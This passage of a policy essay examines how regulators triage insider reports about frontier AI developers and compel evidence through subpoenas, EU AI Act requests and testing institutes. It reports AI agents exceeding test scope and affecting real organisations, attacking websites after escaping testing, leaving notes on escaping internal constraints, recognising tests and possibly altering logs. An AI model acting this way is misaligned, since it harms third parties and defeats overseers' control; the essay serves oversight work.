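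If both readers must agree, about two flagged reports in five are serious, but the agency misses four serious reports instead of two. If either can flag a report, the agency misses almost nothing but has nearly a thousand reports to investigate. The second rule makes more sense when one missed report could lead to a disaster, if the agency has the staff. But two lawyers with the same gaps in their technical knowledge will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second reader will add less than the table shows.

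### Fewer reports that are harder to understand

AI agencies may never have this many reports to sort. The SEC takes tips about every listed company, broker and investment fund in the United States, while only a few companies train frontier models. SB 53's covered employees may be a small part of those companies' staff. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a specialised channel receives 100 reports and 20 are serious. The same reviewer would flag 22, and 18 of those would be serious.

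However, the example assumes that the reviewer recognises 90% of serious reports. Someone who does not understand the subject might recognise only 30%, or six of the twenty, and would probably never find out that they had missed the other fourteen.

If each report took one person two working days, the EU AI Office's three dedicated staff members could handle about 330 a year. Some of those reports may not come from insiders, and an official cannot easily tell an anonymous engineer from an anonymous customer annoyed with a chatbot. The California attorney general's first yearly summary may show how many reports that office receives.

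A reader without training in machine learning could miss the importance of a test score. Suppose an insider reports that a model completed 12% of the tasks in a hacking test, with only one attempt at each. A lawyer may be reassured by the 12% without realizing that a criminal could let the model try a task many times. If the model had a 12% chance at a particular task and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.88²⁰, or about 92%. The testers may also have left out software tools that a real attacker would give the model. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability. When testers do it badly, a low score is weak evidence that the model is safe.

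Another report might mention that the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently elsewhere, so this detail casts doubt on every reassuring result from that test, even though it looks minor.

Gaps in monitoring can also sound minor. A company might say its monitors cover 99% of its models' activity. If the other 1% is where researchers run the newest model without filters, the monitors miss some of the activity that most needs watching. The reader would also have to ask how quickly anyone looks at the alerts and whether the agents can alter their own logs.

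An untrained reader can also overreact. A report that a model "tried to blackmail an engineer" may describe a test whose scenario was written to provoke that behavior. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident similarly excludes a model's deception of its developer when an evaluation was designed to elicit it.

Technical training reduces these mistakes but does not prevent them, as OpenAI's own failure to understand the agents' message board shows.

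Insiders can supply some of the missing expertise. The SEC describes a whistleblower who saved its staff significant time by helping them understand complicated transactions, identifying key witnesses and documents, and assisting with subpoenas. The EU tool's secure inbox would let an anonymous engineer give similar help. But officials must first decide whether a report is worth a reply, and they do this without expert help unless technical staff take part in the sorting, as they do on the US nuclear regulator's allegation boards. A report that starts with a plain explanation of what could go wrong will probably do better than one that starts with the logs.

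### AI-written reports and AI-assisted sorting

Detail is a useful sign of a serious report partly because it takes effort to write, but a language model can now produce a fluent complaint with invented log entries in seconds. The SEC's report for fiscal year 2025 does not mention AI-written tips or explain how two people together sent about 12,000 tips in a year, an average of 16 a day each.

Facts that an official can check are harder to fake convincingly. A report could give the date of a test, the name of a server or the title of an internal document, and the agency could ask the company for the corresponding record. But such details may also reveal who wrote the report.

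Honest reporters can use language models too, for example to turn an engineer's technical notes into plain English or to disguise a recognisable writing style. An OpenAI employee who used ChatGPT for this would be entering the complaint into their employer's product.

AI could also help agencies sort tips. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight* proposes that a language model do an initial sort of the more than 45,000 leads the SEC receives each year, based on how specific and verifiable their allegations are. The SEC's documented plans are more general. In August 2025 it created an AI task force, whose tools are meant to support work such as risk assessments for examinations, according to Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI*. It also has a new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics, which uses the federal government's current term for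 AI. WilmerHale expects this office to spot anomalies earlier and speed up document review. The SEC (2026) also reports in its results for fiscal year 2026 that its enforcement division hired technologists and data specialists.

An AI system could read every report on the day it arrived, so serious reports would not have to wait. But if it flagged 5% of ordinary reports as serious, investigators would have hundreds of false alarms to check. A system trained on old fraud tips would have few or no examples of reports about dangerous models, and might rank an unfamiliar danger low. An agency that bought the system from a frontier developer would have to make sure that the developer could not read reports from its own employees.

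## Technical expertise and enforcement power in separate bodies

After identifying a serious report, an official still has to check whether it is true. In Britain and the United States, many of the government staff best able to check a claim about a frontier model work in bodies that cannot order a company to do anything. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models with the companies' agreement. California's attorney general and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand evidence and sue, but they employ few AI specialists. The EU AI Office handles both technical evaluation and enforcement.

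### Two institutes that test by agreement

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the UK's science department. It tests leading AI systems before public release, works with developers to make those systems safer, and informs policymakers in Britain and allied governments about new risks. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

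Its legal position has changed less. In October 2025 a peer asked whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory functions, and the minister replied by stressing its commitment to scientific research, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a record of parliamentary questions. According to Parallel Parliament, another minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in April 2026 that the institute's role was to build evidence to inform government decisions. He favoured regulating nearly all AI "at the point of use", which in practice means leaving it to the regulators of whatever industry uses it. That approach does little when a developer keeps a model for its own research, because there is no hospital, bank or other outside user whose regulator could act.

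The institute can still get close access to a model. It tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the test ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases. The institute had also deliberately left the internet connection on, which was its standard practice then but no longer is. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute published a report on the incident on 4 August 2026.

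CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops measurements and voluntary standards. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025 and told it to be industry's main government contact for testing. CAISI cannot penalise a company that declines to sign an access agreement.

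### Employees' reports and referrals

Employees can write to either institute, but neither was set up to receive their reports. In March 2026 a member of parliament asked how the UK institute obtains systematic information about incidents involving autonomous systems in critical infrastructure. Narayan answered that it collaborates with leading developers to measure what their models can do, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such collaboration is a poor substitute for reports from employees whose complaints are about the developer.

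Workers who report to the UK institute or CAISI may also lack legal protection. British employment law protects workers most readily when they report to a body on an official list, mostly of regulators, and the institute was not on that list in 2025. In California, SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to "a federal authority". CAISI is federal, but a company could argue that it is not an authority because it has no power over anyone. A report to the UK institute would not qualify under SB 53.

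If an institute confirmed an employee's claim, its ability to tell an enforcement agency would depend partly on its agreement with the company, and the detailed terms of such agreements are generally confidential. CAISI's staff also have to consider the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Publication is one way around the problem, since any enforcement agency can read a public report such as the UK institute's from August. But that report concerned the institute's own test, and a finding based on documents lent by the company would be harder to publish.

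Elected politicians have had trouble reaching the institute. The House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September that a request for a meeting made almost two months earlier was confirmed only that week.

### Two agencies that can sue

The California attorney general's office enforces SB 53 and the state's consumer protection law. The FTC can act if a company deceives the public about its safety practices, or if a practice is unfair, which broadly means it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. Both agencies can compel a company to produce documents, but neither routinely receives unreleased models, so their lawyers would normally see one only after a dispute had begun.

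The attorney general's office prosecutes crimes and defends the state in court, and the FTC reviews mergers and pursues fraud. Both are large organisations with many duties besides overseeing AI companies. They can hire outside experts for a case, as litigants regularly do. This works better for a lawsuit that will last years than for a report about a model due for release next month, because it takes time to find an expert with no ties to the company, and the expert must then learn how its systems work.

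The table includes the EU AI Office for comparison. Some figures are a year or two old, and those for the attorney general and the FTC cover all their work.

| Body | Staff and money | Access to unreleased models | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year (2025); another £120 million promised (October 2026) | By agreement with each company | Research body in a government department; cannot issue orders |
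| CAISI | Up to $10 million for its predecessor (2024) | By agreement, first signed in August 2024 | Part of a standards agency; cannot issue orders |
| California attorney general | Several thousand staff and a budget above $1 billion (2025) | No routine access | SB 53 (since January 2026) and consumer law; can compel evidence and sue |
| FTC | About 1,300 staff and $426 million (2024) | No routine access | Federal law against unfair and deceptive practices; can compel evidence and sue |
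| EU AI Office | 36 people in the evaluation unit (July 2026) | Can demand access, but the AI Act's reach before release is disputed | EU AI Act; can evaluate and fine (since August 2026) |

### The EU AI Office

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Just before these powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people. Two months later Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarised a New York Times article that put the Office's AI safety unit at about 40. The two figures probably describe the same unit. Both are smaller than the technical staff of the UK institute, which has no enforcement powers.

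The Office used its new powers quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The Office needs staff to check the answers, and eight think tanks have asked the Commission to expand the team from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from the Czech site AI Founders. That would mean a net gain of about 30 people a year, hired from a small pool of engineers whom the companies also want and can pay far more. AI Founders expects a team of 36 to act mainly on complaints rather than check companies systematically. If so, an insider's report could count for more now than it would with a larger staff, provided that someone has time to check it.

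Outside contractors can supply some of the missing expertise. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for six technical assistance contracts worth about €9 million in total, on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A contractor can prepare tests in advance, so the Office need not start designing one when a report arrives. The Office would have to check whether the contractor also works for the developer the report concerns.

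The AI Act also created a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or meets the criteria for the strictest duties but hasn't been classified that way. An alert must identify a contact at the provider and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. After informing the board of member states' representatives, the Commission may use its powers to investigate, but it does not have to. The panel can also ask the Office to demand information from a provider.

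Company insiders have no formal right to trigger an alert. But an alert may include information the panel gathered on its own initiative, so an expert who heard a credible account from an insider could bring it to the rest of the panel. Officials would find it harder to dismiss an alert backed by named scientists than an anonymous message in the whistleblower inbox. The panel would still need facts, and most of its members have no more access to an unreleased model than the public does.

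It is not settled how far any of this applies before a model's release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before they come out. But the article Uuk summarised said the act generally exempts testing before release, which left it unclear whether the act covered the attack on Hugging Face. The Office has an easier case when a model is headed for the European market, but the exemption is a serious obstacle for an internal research model like the main one in that attack. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said after the summer's incidents that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

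### Checking an insider's claim

An examiner would have to do four things to find out whether the San Francisco engineer was right about her virus test.

The examiner has to find the right version of the model. Developers save many snapshots of a model during training, and two of them can behave very differently. If the engineer saw a test of a March snapshot, the company could truthfully answer that the June version refuses such requests. The examiner needs the training records to identify the snapshot, and some way to run it. The weights can stay on the company's computers, but someone must make sure the company keeps them. Public documents may not even name the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Mythos 5 and a model it calls only "Model 2".

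To **rerun the test**, the examiner needs the original questions, the scoring method, the tools the model had and the number of attempts it was allowed. The model must also run without the filters that would block dangerous requests, and a biologist has to judge the answers. Testing through an ordinary customer's access would show how the filters perform but might reveal little about the model behind them.

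Even good remote access may not be enough to determine what a model can do. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release, but the tasks were not hard enough to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that progress was roughly on trend, relying partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

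Chance matters as well. In the UK institute's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%. If that were the true rate and the runs were independent, an examiner who repeated the test five times would have a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong:

(34 ÷ 43)⁵ ≈ 0.31

Ten runs would reduce the chance to about 10%, so a company that reruns a worrying test a few times and reports a clean result has shown very little.

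An examiner can also inspect the company's logs, which record what happened on the original occasion and so can confirm an event that no rerun would repeat. The examiner needs to search the company's storage directly, or at least know what it contains, because a company can miss things even when it is looking for them. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models wrote and did in tests, and found the three break-ins that it disclosed that month. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, which the company found after staff assembling material for METR in August came across a set of transcripts that the first scan had missed.

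Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, and Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed those and found no further incidents of similar severity. At one minute per flagged transcript, one person would need about 153,000 hours, or roughly ninety years of full-time work. All 36 people in the EU's evaluation unit, working together, would need two and a half years. Any outside examiner would have to use AI for most of the reading and then decide whether to trust a developer's model to review its own conduct.

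Examiners need to interview staff, because logs rarely show why a manager judged a result harmless or whether anyone objected. They have to know whom to ask and be able to speak to them without a company lawyer present. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR worked from internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Employees speak more freely if they trust that nobody will punish them, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have weakened that trust.

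Interviews and log searches can also expose the insider. If only four people saw the engineer's test result and an official asks for that file by name, the company will have a short list of suspects. A careful examiner would protect the engineer by requesting every biology test from the same three months and asking the whole team the same questions, though this means more reading.

The UK institute has shown that it can run such tests, but it gets logs and interviews only if the company agrees. Bonta's office can demand the logs and question staff under oath, but it would need someone to interpret the logs.

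### Evidence missing from the public version

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report show how much an examiner can miss by reading only what a company publishes. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. They worked solely from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

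They agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

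The two OpenAI employees complained about monitoring in their e-mails to executives. If an Anthropic employee made a similar complaint, an official who checked it against the public report could wrongly conclude that the employee was exaggerating.

Another example is Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its own research. In its public report, Anthropic said the work was going significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a critical commentary, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but most readers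 would have taken it to mean well below two.

Anthropic uses the pace of its research as a warning sign. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators, who had seen the private report and much other internal data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

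Outsiders cannot check most of that reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and such redactions don't necessarily hide wrongdoing. But to check the reasoning, an enforcement agency would have to obtain the private version or find an insider who had read both versions.

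### Whether to separate testing from enforcement

The main argument for keeping testers separate from prosecutors is that companies will be more candid with the testers. A company that expects a tester to pass everything to a litigator will have its lawyers review each answer, and may hand over only what the law requires. An engineer talking to another engineer is more likely to mention an odd, unexplained result. Voluntary access can also begin while a model is still in training, without a suspected offence or a court's permission.

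METR's work in 2026 gives this argument some support. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) describes its examination early that year of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies took part, though no law required them to. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic was giving METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems. The fourth break-in came to light because Anthropic was preparing transcripts for an outside evaluator that could not have demanded them.

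The argument against voluntary arrangements is that a company can end them when they become inconvenient, which is also when the public most needs them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, but Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has granted METR. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies.

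Government institutes are more independent than METR because a ministry pays them, but developers can revoke their access too. This gives the institutes a reason to be tactful, since if one of them publicly embarrassed a developer, other developers might offer it less access to their next models. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the UK institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

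Separation also causes delay. If the UK institute or CAISI confirmed the engineer's claim, it would first have to work out whether it could tell anyone. An enforcement agency might then have to obtain the same evidence again through legal process before a court would accept it. The company could release the model in the meantime, even if each body acted properly.

Europe's combined office avoids a handover between technical experts and enforcers, but it does not yet have enough staff, and developers may be guarded with an office that can fine them. They may hold back less than the argument for separation implies, though, because they have commercial reasons to want a respected tester's approval and might keep cooperating with one even if it could pass its findings to a regulator.

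Britain and the United States could test ways to link their AI testing institutes to enforcement agencies without merging them. Each testing agreement could include a clause that lets the institute send evidence of a serious danger to a named enforcement agency within, say, five days, and that protects employees who speak to the testers. Companies might share less under such a clause, and a trial with one developer would give some idea of how much less.

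## How regulators obtain evidence from an AI developer

An insider can tell an agency what happened, but the agency usually needs the company's own records to prove it. Officials can start by requesting them in a letter and, in the United States, can eventually ask a judge to hold the company in contempt. The table lists these tools roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Tool | Example from the 2026 investigations | If the company refuses |
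|---|---|---|
| Voluntary questions | Letter from 15 states to OpenAI | No direct penalty |
| Request for information | EU AI Office, from 24 August | Possible fine |
| Binding decision or investigative subpoena | Alabama and California | EU: fine. US: the agency can go to court |
| Compelled testimony | US Federal Trade Commission | The agency can go to court |
| Access to the model | None reported | EU: fine |
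| Court order to comply | None reported | Contempt of court |

### Voluntary questions

The 15 state attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in early August asked it to preserve records. They also asked it to protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, and to stop the tests until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI did not have to agree to these requests. The request to preserve records still has some force, because American courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence after it learns that a lawsuit is likely.

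Until August, the EU AI Office could do little more than ask AI developers for evidence. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the Office's approach in that period as very cooperative. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post and urged the Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

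### Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, demand the documents that the act requires a provider to draw up, plus any other information it needs to check the provider's compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines. A provider's lawyers may respond on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

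Under Article 101, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request, or sends an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine for incomplete answers is probably the most useful to an official with an insider's report, because a company with something to hide is more likely to leave out a document than to forge one.

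Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an API (the interface other software uses to send questions to a model) or by other technical means, and it can ask for source code. A provider that refuses access can be fined up to the same maximum.

Before evaluating a model, the Office must consult the board of member states' representatives, and it needs one of two grounds. It may evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it obtained under Article 91 was insufficient. It may also evaluate one of the most advanced models to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The second ground doesn't require the Office to request documents first, so an insider's report about a dangerous ability could lead to an evaluation sooner than a report about missing paperwork.

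Neither article allows officials to question employees under oath or search a company's offices. If managers discussed a risk but wrote nothing down, the Office may learn of the conversation only if someone who was there chooses to use the whistleblower tool.

### The AI Office's first requests

The Office made its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, asking about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer further questions about their duties under Article 55.

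Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not tell Euractiv which companies had received requests. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, puts the number at more than thirty and says that the Commission confirmed the requests at a briefing on 1 September. It describes one set of questions about the safety of the most advanced models and another about copyright, which went especially to companies that had skipped voluntary talks with the Office or had not published the required summary of their training data.

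OpenAI and Anthropic were named in October as recipients of information requests from the EU AI Office. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office asked both companies about the summer's break-ins after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said the questions addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August batch or came later.

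The August requests were titled "Simple request for information", a phrase also used in EU competition law. Under that law, the Commission can ask a company for information by simple request or by formal decision. A company cannot be fined for leaving a simple request unanswered, but it can be fined for giving a wrong or misleading answer. If the Commission adopts a formal decision, the company has to answer. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, provides for the same two kinds of request.

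Article 91 of the AI Act does not distinguish between simple requests and binding decisions, and Article 101 provides for fines when a provider fails to comply with a request. The title suggests that the Office intends to start with a simple request and issue a binding decision only if needed. A provider that treated a simple request as optional would still be taking a risk, because the wording of Article 101 appears to allow a fine for not responding.

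### California's subpoenas to OpenAI

California's Government Code lets the head of a state department, including the attorney general, issue subpoenas for documents and testimony on any matter within the department's jurisdiction. The department head does not need to file a lawsuit first or show that anyone has broken the law. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the state's supreme court compared this power to a grand jury's, which can investigate on suspicion alone or to make sure people are obeying the law. A single credible report from an insider is therefore enough to justify a subpoena.

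If a company refuses to comply with a subpoena, the attorney general must petition a court to enforce it. Under *Brovelli*, the judge applies three requirements: the department must have authority to make the inquiry, the demand must be definite enough, and the information must be reasonably relevant. If all three are met, the judge orders the company to comply, and continued refusal is contempt of court.

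California Attorney General Rob Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, during an investigation he had announced earlier that month. His *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the subpoena covered incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models, a wider subject than the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta had sued OpenAI by mid-November. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that his complaint alleges OpenAI "failed to substantially comply".

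According to the complaint, OpenAI supplied blog posts, other public information, and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" that described selected incidents in general terms. Bonta says the company refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents" it knew of.

OpenAI gave Bonta's office its count of more than 80 losses of control during testing. At the press conference, Bonta said the company had failed to provide details about dozens of these incidents, according to Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. The count alone is hard to use because, without dates, logs and the names of the models, an investigator cannot tell whether the incidents were closer to opening a forbidden web page or attacking a hospital.

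The external communications may be warnings to the victims. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI said on the day of the subpoena that it had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations. If those notices are the documents Bonta received, OpenAI gave him only some of them, with passages blacked out. He could ask the recipients for unredacted copies.

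This is Bonta's account, and no court has tested it yet. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Pusateri, said the company had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office to share information and would continue to do so. In that statement, he did not address the charge that OpenAI withheld details. The company may have had defensible reasons to withhold details, such as protecting the victims' confidential information, and less than seven weeks passed between the subpoena and the lawsuit.

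News coverage of the suit mentions no separate petition to enforce the subpoena. Bonta may not need one, because the lawsuit lets him demand documents from the defendant, put written questions to it and examine witnesses under oath. A judge settles disputes about what each side must hand over. But this process follows the timetable of a civil case, and the defendant can use the same tools.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

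The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The investigation had begun in the summer and concerned possible breaches of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

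In consumer protection cases, the FTC can issue an order called a civil investigative demand, which can require documents, written answers or sworn testimony. A recipient that objects can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel the demand. If the recipient still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it.

Testimony can fill gaps that documents leave. An investigator could ask the on-call staff who advised against stopping the test on 27 June what they had looked at, whom they told and whether anyone disagreed, and staff who lied would risk prosecution.

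Agencies can also question former employees. According to Duball, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed had been its contact with two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, in the reviews of the Hugging Face incident. Someone in that position would know which records the evaluators asked for and which they received. A confidentiality agreement does not normally excuse a witness from answering a subpoena, so a compelled interview can also help a former employee who wants to talk but fears being sued for breach of contract.

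### Asking for a document by name

In June 2026, weeks after an OpenAI team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission, 42 states subpoenaed the company. According to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, they wanted records about advertising, how the company keeps users engaged, its handling of consumer and health data, and ChatGPT's treatment of minors and elderly people. None of those subjects covers the testing of unreleased models. The states had the legal power to ask about such testing a month before the attack on Hugging Face, but they had no public reason to, and an insider could have given them one.

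Alabama's subpoena shows what officials can ask for once an incident is public. On 24 August, the state's attorney general, Steve Marshall, who had signed the 15-state letter, announced an investigation under Alabama's law against deceptive trade practices, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). His office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 demands, several of them very broad. One seeks all documents "relating to" the July intrusion or the testing that led to it, and the subpoena defines "relating to" as covering anything relevant in any way. Another seeks every document about any other incident in which an OpenAI model entered a computer system without authorisation, and sets no starting date.

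Other demands are much narrower and use details that came from the press and from OpenAI. One covers all material about agents that "left notes apparently for future versions of itself", including instructions for escaping the company's internal constraints. Marshall's office took those words from a Reuters article based on unnamed sources, who may or may not have worked at OpenAI. Another demand names ExploitGym, a hacking test, and quotes OpenAI's blog post.

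An insider could supply more of them, and earlier. The table below compares Alabama's broad demand with a hypothetical guided one, which uses facts that OpenAI's staff knew in June and the company later published.

| | Broad demand | Demand guided by an insider |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | All documents relating to the July intrusion or the testing that led to it | The security alert of 27 June, the responders' messages about it and the advice not to stop the test |
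| What officials must already know | That an intrusion happened | That an alert happened and who dealt with it |
| Likely volume | Very large | A few dozen documents |
| How the company could leave something out | Choose search terms that miss it | Deny that a named record exists |
| Danger to the source | Low | High if few people knew |

The difference in volume matters to a small office. If the broad demand produced 300,000 documents and a reviewer could read 50 an hour, reading them all would take 6,000 hours, more than three years of one person's work. Sixty documents would take just over an hour. AI tools can shorten the larger job, but someone still has to specify what to look for.

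Officials who know that a document exists can also check whether the developer's response is complete. Alabama requires whoever compiles OpenAI's response to sign an affidavit of compliance. If an insider has described a particular e-mail and the response omits it, officials have grounds to challenge the affidavit. Without the insider, they might never notice the omission. Similarly, the EU's AI Office can fine a developer for an incomplete answer only if it finds out that something is missing.

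Bonta could use this kind of help now. Someone who worked on OpenAI's incident reviews might know whether the company kept a list of the 80 or more losses of control, what it called the list and who maintained it. Officials could then demand the list.

Alabama tried to find such people through the company. Its subpoena orders OpenAI to identify every employee who has raised "any concern or complaint" about the safety or security of model testing, and to produce the related documents. That should cover the two employees who emailed executives months before the attack. But it also makes the company list its internal critics, some of whom may have secretly spoken to a regulator. An agency could reduce the danger by first asking for the complaints with the names removed, then requesting particular names later.

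### Trade secrets

OpenAI and its competitors have good reason to protect their training methods and model weights, which rivals and foreign governments would like to steal. In most American investigations, a company can cite trade secrets to negotiate how officials will see a document, but can seldom cite them to withhold it. Officials might agree to read the most sensitive files on the company's premises, or a court might restrict who can see them. California makes it a crime for officials to disclose confidential business information they obtain by subpoena, except in limited circumstances such as court testimony. The AI Act also requires the Commission to protect confidential information.

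Redaction causes more trouble, because a company can hand over the requested documents with the useful parts removed. Alabama's subpoena instructions forbid OpenAI to redact anything except legally privileged material, so the company could not redact material as a trade secret without challenging the subpoena's terms.

Insiders who hand over documents face a similar problem. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to an American official solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. The San Francisco engineer from the earlier example suspects a danger but not a breach of the law, so the act may not protect her. Describing the test result and telling officials where to find it would be safer for her than copying the file.

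### Legal privilege

Privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice, and material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. After a serious incident, a company often has its lawyers commission the investigation, partly in the hope that the findings will be privileged. This does not always work. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach because the bank would have commissioned a similar report without any lawsuit.

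Legal privilege does not cover the underlying facts. A company can withhold a lawyer's memo about an agent's escape, but it cannot make the agent's logs privileged by emailing them to the lawyer. Alabama requires OpenAI to list each document it withholds, with the date, author, recipients and basis for claiming privilege. If an insider has told an official that an engineer wrote a report before any lawyer was involved, the official can use that list to dispute the claim that the report is privileged.

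EU law may protect fewer of a company's legal communications from regulators than US law does. In the *Akzo Nobel* case of 2010, the EU's highest court held that communications with a company's in-house lawyers are not privileged in competition investigations. If the courts apply the same rule to the AI Act, the AI Office could obtain a memo from OpenAI's legal department even if it would be privileged in California.

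An insider should also be careful about sending a lawyer's memo to an agency, because investigators who read privileged material may have to hand the case to colleagues who have not seen it.

### Litigation over scope

Developers are more likely to challenge a broad demand for documents. OpenAI could argue that Alabama's order is too vague or goes beyond a consumer protection inquiry, because it covers every unauthorised intrusion by any OpenAI model and has no starting date. An agency could much more easily defend a request for the records of one alert on one day.

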